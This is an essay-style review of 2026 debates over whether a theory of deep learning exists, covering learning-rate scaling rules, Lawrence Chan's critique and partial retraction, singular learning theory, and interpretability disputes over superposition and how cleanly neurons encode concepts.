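A rule about batch size is an example of this type of prediction. Two steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, on batches whose average gradients are g₁ and g₂, move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). One step on both batches together, at twice the learning rate, moves them by −2η × (g₁ + g₂)/2, which is the same if we ignore the small change in the gradient between the two steps. An engineer who increases the batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples should therefore multiply the learning rate by four. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues argued in 2022 that with the Adam optimizer the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so here it should only double.

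Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down for many small or hand-built networks, and they think it is too low-level to deal with meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

They also list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade, but predicting which tasks a trained language model will fail is not among them. Theorists have no general way to solve networks that are both deep and nonlinear. They lack a mathematical description of natural data, an agreed measure of the simplicity that networks tend towards, and a formal definition of a feature. Nobody knows whether real networks are approximations to infinite ones, how many training settings a full theory could eliminate, or how to predict scaling exponents for realistic models. It is also unclear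 why sharpness rises during training and how it affects generalisation, why Adam beats plain gradient descent on language models, and in what sense separately trained models learn similar representations.

### Old failures and large models

People have looked for a theory of machine learning for decades without finding one, which might suggest that none is possible. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent and offer far more to measure, that researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the field, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This reply is reasonable but limited. Much of the earlier effort went into worst-case guarantees, so its failure is only weak evidence against a theory of typical behaviour, and it is not evidence for one.

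Another objection is that language models are far more complicated than any network that theorists can solve. Simon and colleagues agree that theory will take a long time to reach them. Meanwhile, they hope for "local theories" of small parts of the process. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for training settings, better optimisers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's answers back to training examples. Scaling laws are a doubtful example, because researchers measured them before anyone had a theory to explain them.

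Some critics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients cannot describe it. Simon and colleagues answer that people can study deep learning at three levels, much as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics corresponds to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

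The analogy makes it plausible that work at one level can help with work at another. But some explanations of behaviour don't require the lowest level. For example, the estimate of how often a base model gets birthdays wrong requires a count of facts and an assumption about calibration, but not a description of how the weights changed during training.

### If AI finds the theory first

AI systems may work out how deep learning works before people do, though Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory. They expect human experts to remain involved while the breakthroughs happen. They add that theory is already useful, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can read.

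The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the first part of this reply. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day in October that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The leading AI companies also believe they could be close to automating AI research.

Success in mathematics may not carry over directly to a theory of deep learning. The exponential time hypothesis has an exact statement, so researchers knew what would refute it. Several of the ten open problems have no such statement. Researchers would first have to decide what "feature" or "similar representation" should mean, and a proof checker cannot verify that they chose well. But experiments on small networks need few resources and are easy to repeat, which suits automated researchers as much as human ones.

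If an AI system found a general theory, that would show that one is possible. The objection is therefore about whether people should spend their careers looking for one.

### Lawrence Chan's criticism and partial retraction

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan finds the reply about AI the weakest of the five, largely because he doubts that current theory is useful. He thinks Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. In his view, theorists have mainly used learning mechanics to explain facts that experiments had already established.

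Chan concedes that theory has had one notable practical success, rules such as μP for scaling training settings, but says engineers could have found these by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers have told him that academic theory of this kind has not helped them with large language models. Experiments on μP partly support his view, since most of its benefit came from a single change that needs very little theory.

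He also thinks the programme aims too low. It offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Even if it achieved everything its supporters want, he would not call it a scientific theory of deep learning, because it would cover only some aspects of the subject.

Days later he partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated theories of infinite width mostly with the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks that do not learn features, and had credited μP to Greg Yang alone. On rereading the literature, he saw that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain, which studied how signals pass through networks with random weights. In a very wide network with random weights, the inputs to each layer's units follow a normal distribution, and theorists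 can calculate its variances and correlations from those of the previous layer. Yang's framework also covered training and included both the lazy and the rich limits as special cases.

Chan conceded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and predictions that experiments confirmed. But he still considers it far from established that a theory will explain why overparameterised networks generalise, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. The complaint about usefulness also mostly holds, since μP is the only clear application he names, and he says it is probably not what matters for safety.

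Other critics of classical theory want to build on singular learning theory, which measures the volume of weights close to the best fit. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that the classical approach makes the wrong assumptions and has the wrong objectives, and that a useful theory will probably have to start from singular learning theory. One commenter on Chan's second post thought that singular learning theory had already explained why networks generalise, but others replied that it describes Bayesian learners and shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, without showing why those solutions are good.

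They also argued about how much data the theory needs. Its main formulas keep only the terms that dominate when there are many examples, and one commenter suspected that the neglected terms matter more in heavily overparameterised networks. A defender answered that physicists routinely use such approximations successfully and that only experiments can show where they fail.

### Reading the trained network

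Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide what Chan finds missing, an account of the algorithms inside a particular trained network. They produced the explanations of modular addition and of induction heads. Large models seemed much harder because many of their units, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share a neuron, so researchers trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

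In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026), who works at the start-up Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. He helped find the example that introduced superposition to the field, in which an image network called InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so nothing was hidden there. He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on design problems and weak tools. When he retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

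He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern learns to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

His figures for language models are preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. (A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a pole.) Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on where one sets the threshold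 for "one thing", which matters because almost any two jobs look related with enough imagination. The idea would have stronger support if someone used a neuron's early behaviour to predict which offshoots it will grow.

The essay had a mixed reception. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose group explained the modular addition network, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far.

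Later work supports part of the argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" in response to seemingly unrelated prompts, for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

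Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the lists of numbers passed between layers but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata's findings about neurons do not count against the theory that crowded features produce scaling laws, because that theory is about the lists.

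Even if its neurons are clean, a model might still be hard to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word fragment. The test keeps the most active neurons, sets the others to zero, and finds the smallest share that can be kept without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

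Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single fragment, at one per second, would take more than three days without a break. Cammarata's 90 per cent refers to how many parts have a simple description, while Hilton's 0.01 per cent refers to how much of the whole anyone understands, so both could be roughly right. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent figure.

### What a theory has to do

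Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics can support interpretability rather than compete with it, by defining ideas that interpretability researchers use informally and explaining how mechanisms form during training. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) illustrates the demand for such work. The essay tries to reconcile circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out a task, with gradient descent, and concludes that the hard part is saying what a circuit is and where one ends.

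The two programmes nevertheless explain different things. Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts a network's overall behaviour without tracking each part, as a theory of gases predicts pressure without following any molecule. Someone who wants to know whether a particular model will give honest answers needs something closer to an account of the individual parts. Wilson, who thinks decades-old bounds already account for generalisation, asks for less than either. Simon and colleagues accept that networks tend towards simple solutions but want to know how training produces that tendency. Much of the disagreement over whether a theory exists therefore comes from differences in what people want it to predict.

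Chan relies heavily on a separate test, usefulness, which is a good reason to fund a theory but an unreliable guide to whether it is true. He says toy models of superposition have arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in its products. Six months later, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. If both are right, a mistaken picture of how networks work produced a useful tool. Conversely, μP rests on careful mathematics, but a formula fitted to experiments did better than μP on a model with 12 billion weights.

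In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that an idea from a simplified setting should predict a pattern that researchers can look for in real networks, along with the conditions under which the pattern should fade. This test doesn't depend on usefulness or on a theorem. For example, the theory of lazy training implies that a real network should follow its straight-line approximation early in training, more closely if it is wide, and then depart from it as its features change. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues compared image networks with their straight-line approximations in 2019. Claims about neurons and about scaling can meet the same standard without forming one theory.

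### Data or learning

Some critics say the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. A commenter on Chan's first post took the objection further, arguing that theories of learning have become sophisticated but still explain little about leading models, so the missing complexity is probably in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive that from the loss functions of the three tasks.

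Chan replied that the random-label experiments of 2016 had already shown that a theory of generalisation must take account of what the network is learning. He added that the learner matters too, since a rock does not generalise from any amount of data.

Experiments on language models support both sides. The months form a circle in word vectors computed directly from counts of word pairs, so the circle comes mostly from the data. But models trained on text both forwards and backwards could answer reversed questions that ordinary models trained on the same text could not, so that difference came from the training.

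Chan also asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists, whether in the data or in the learning. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a successful learner must suit its data, but not that this fit has an explanation shorter than a list of the data and the weights.
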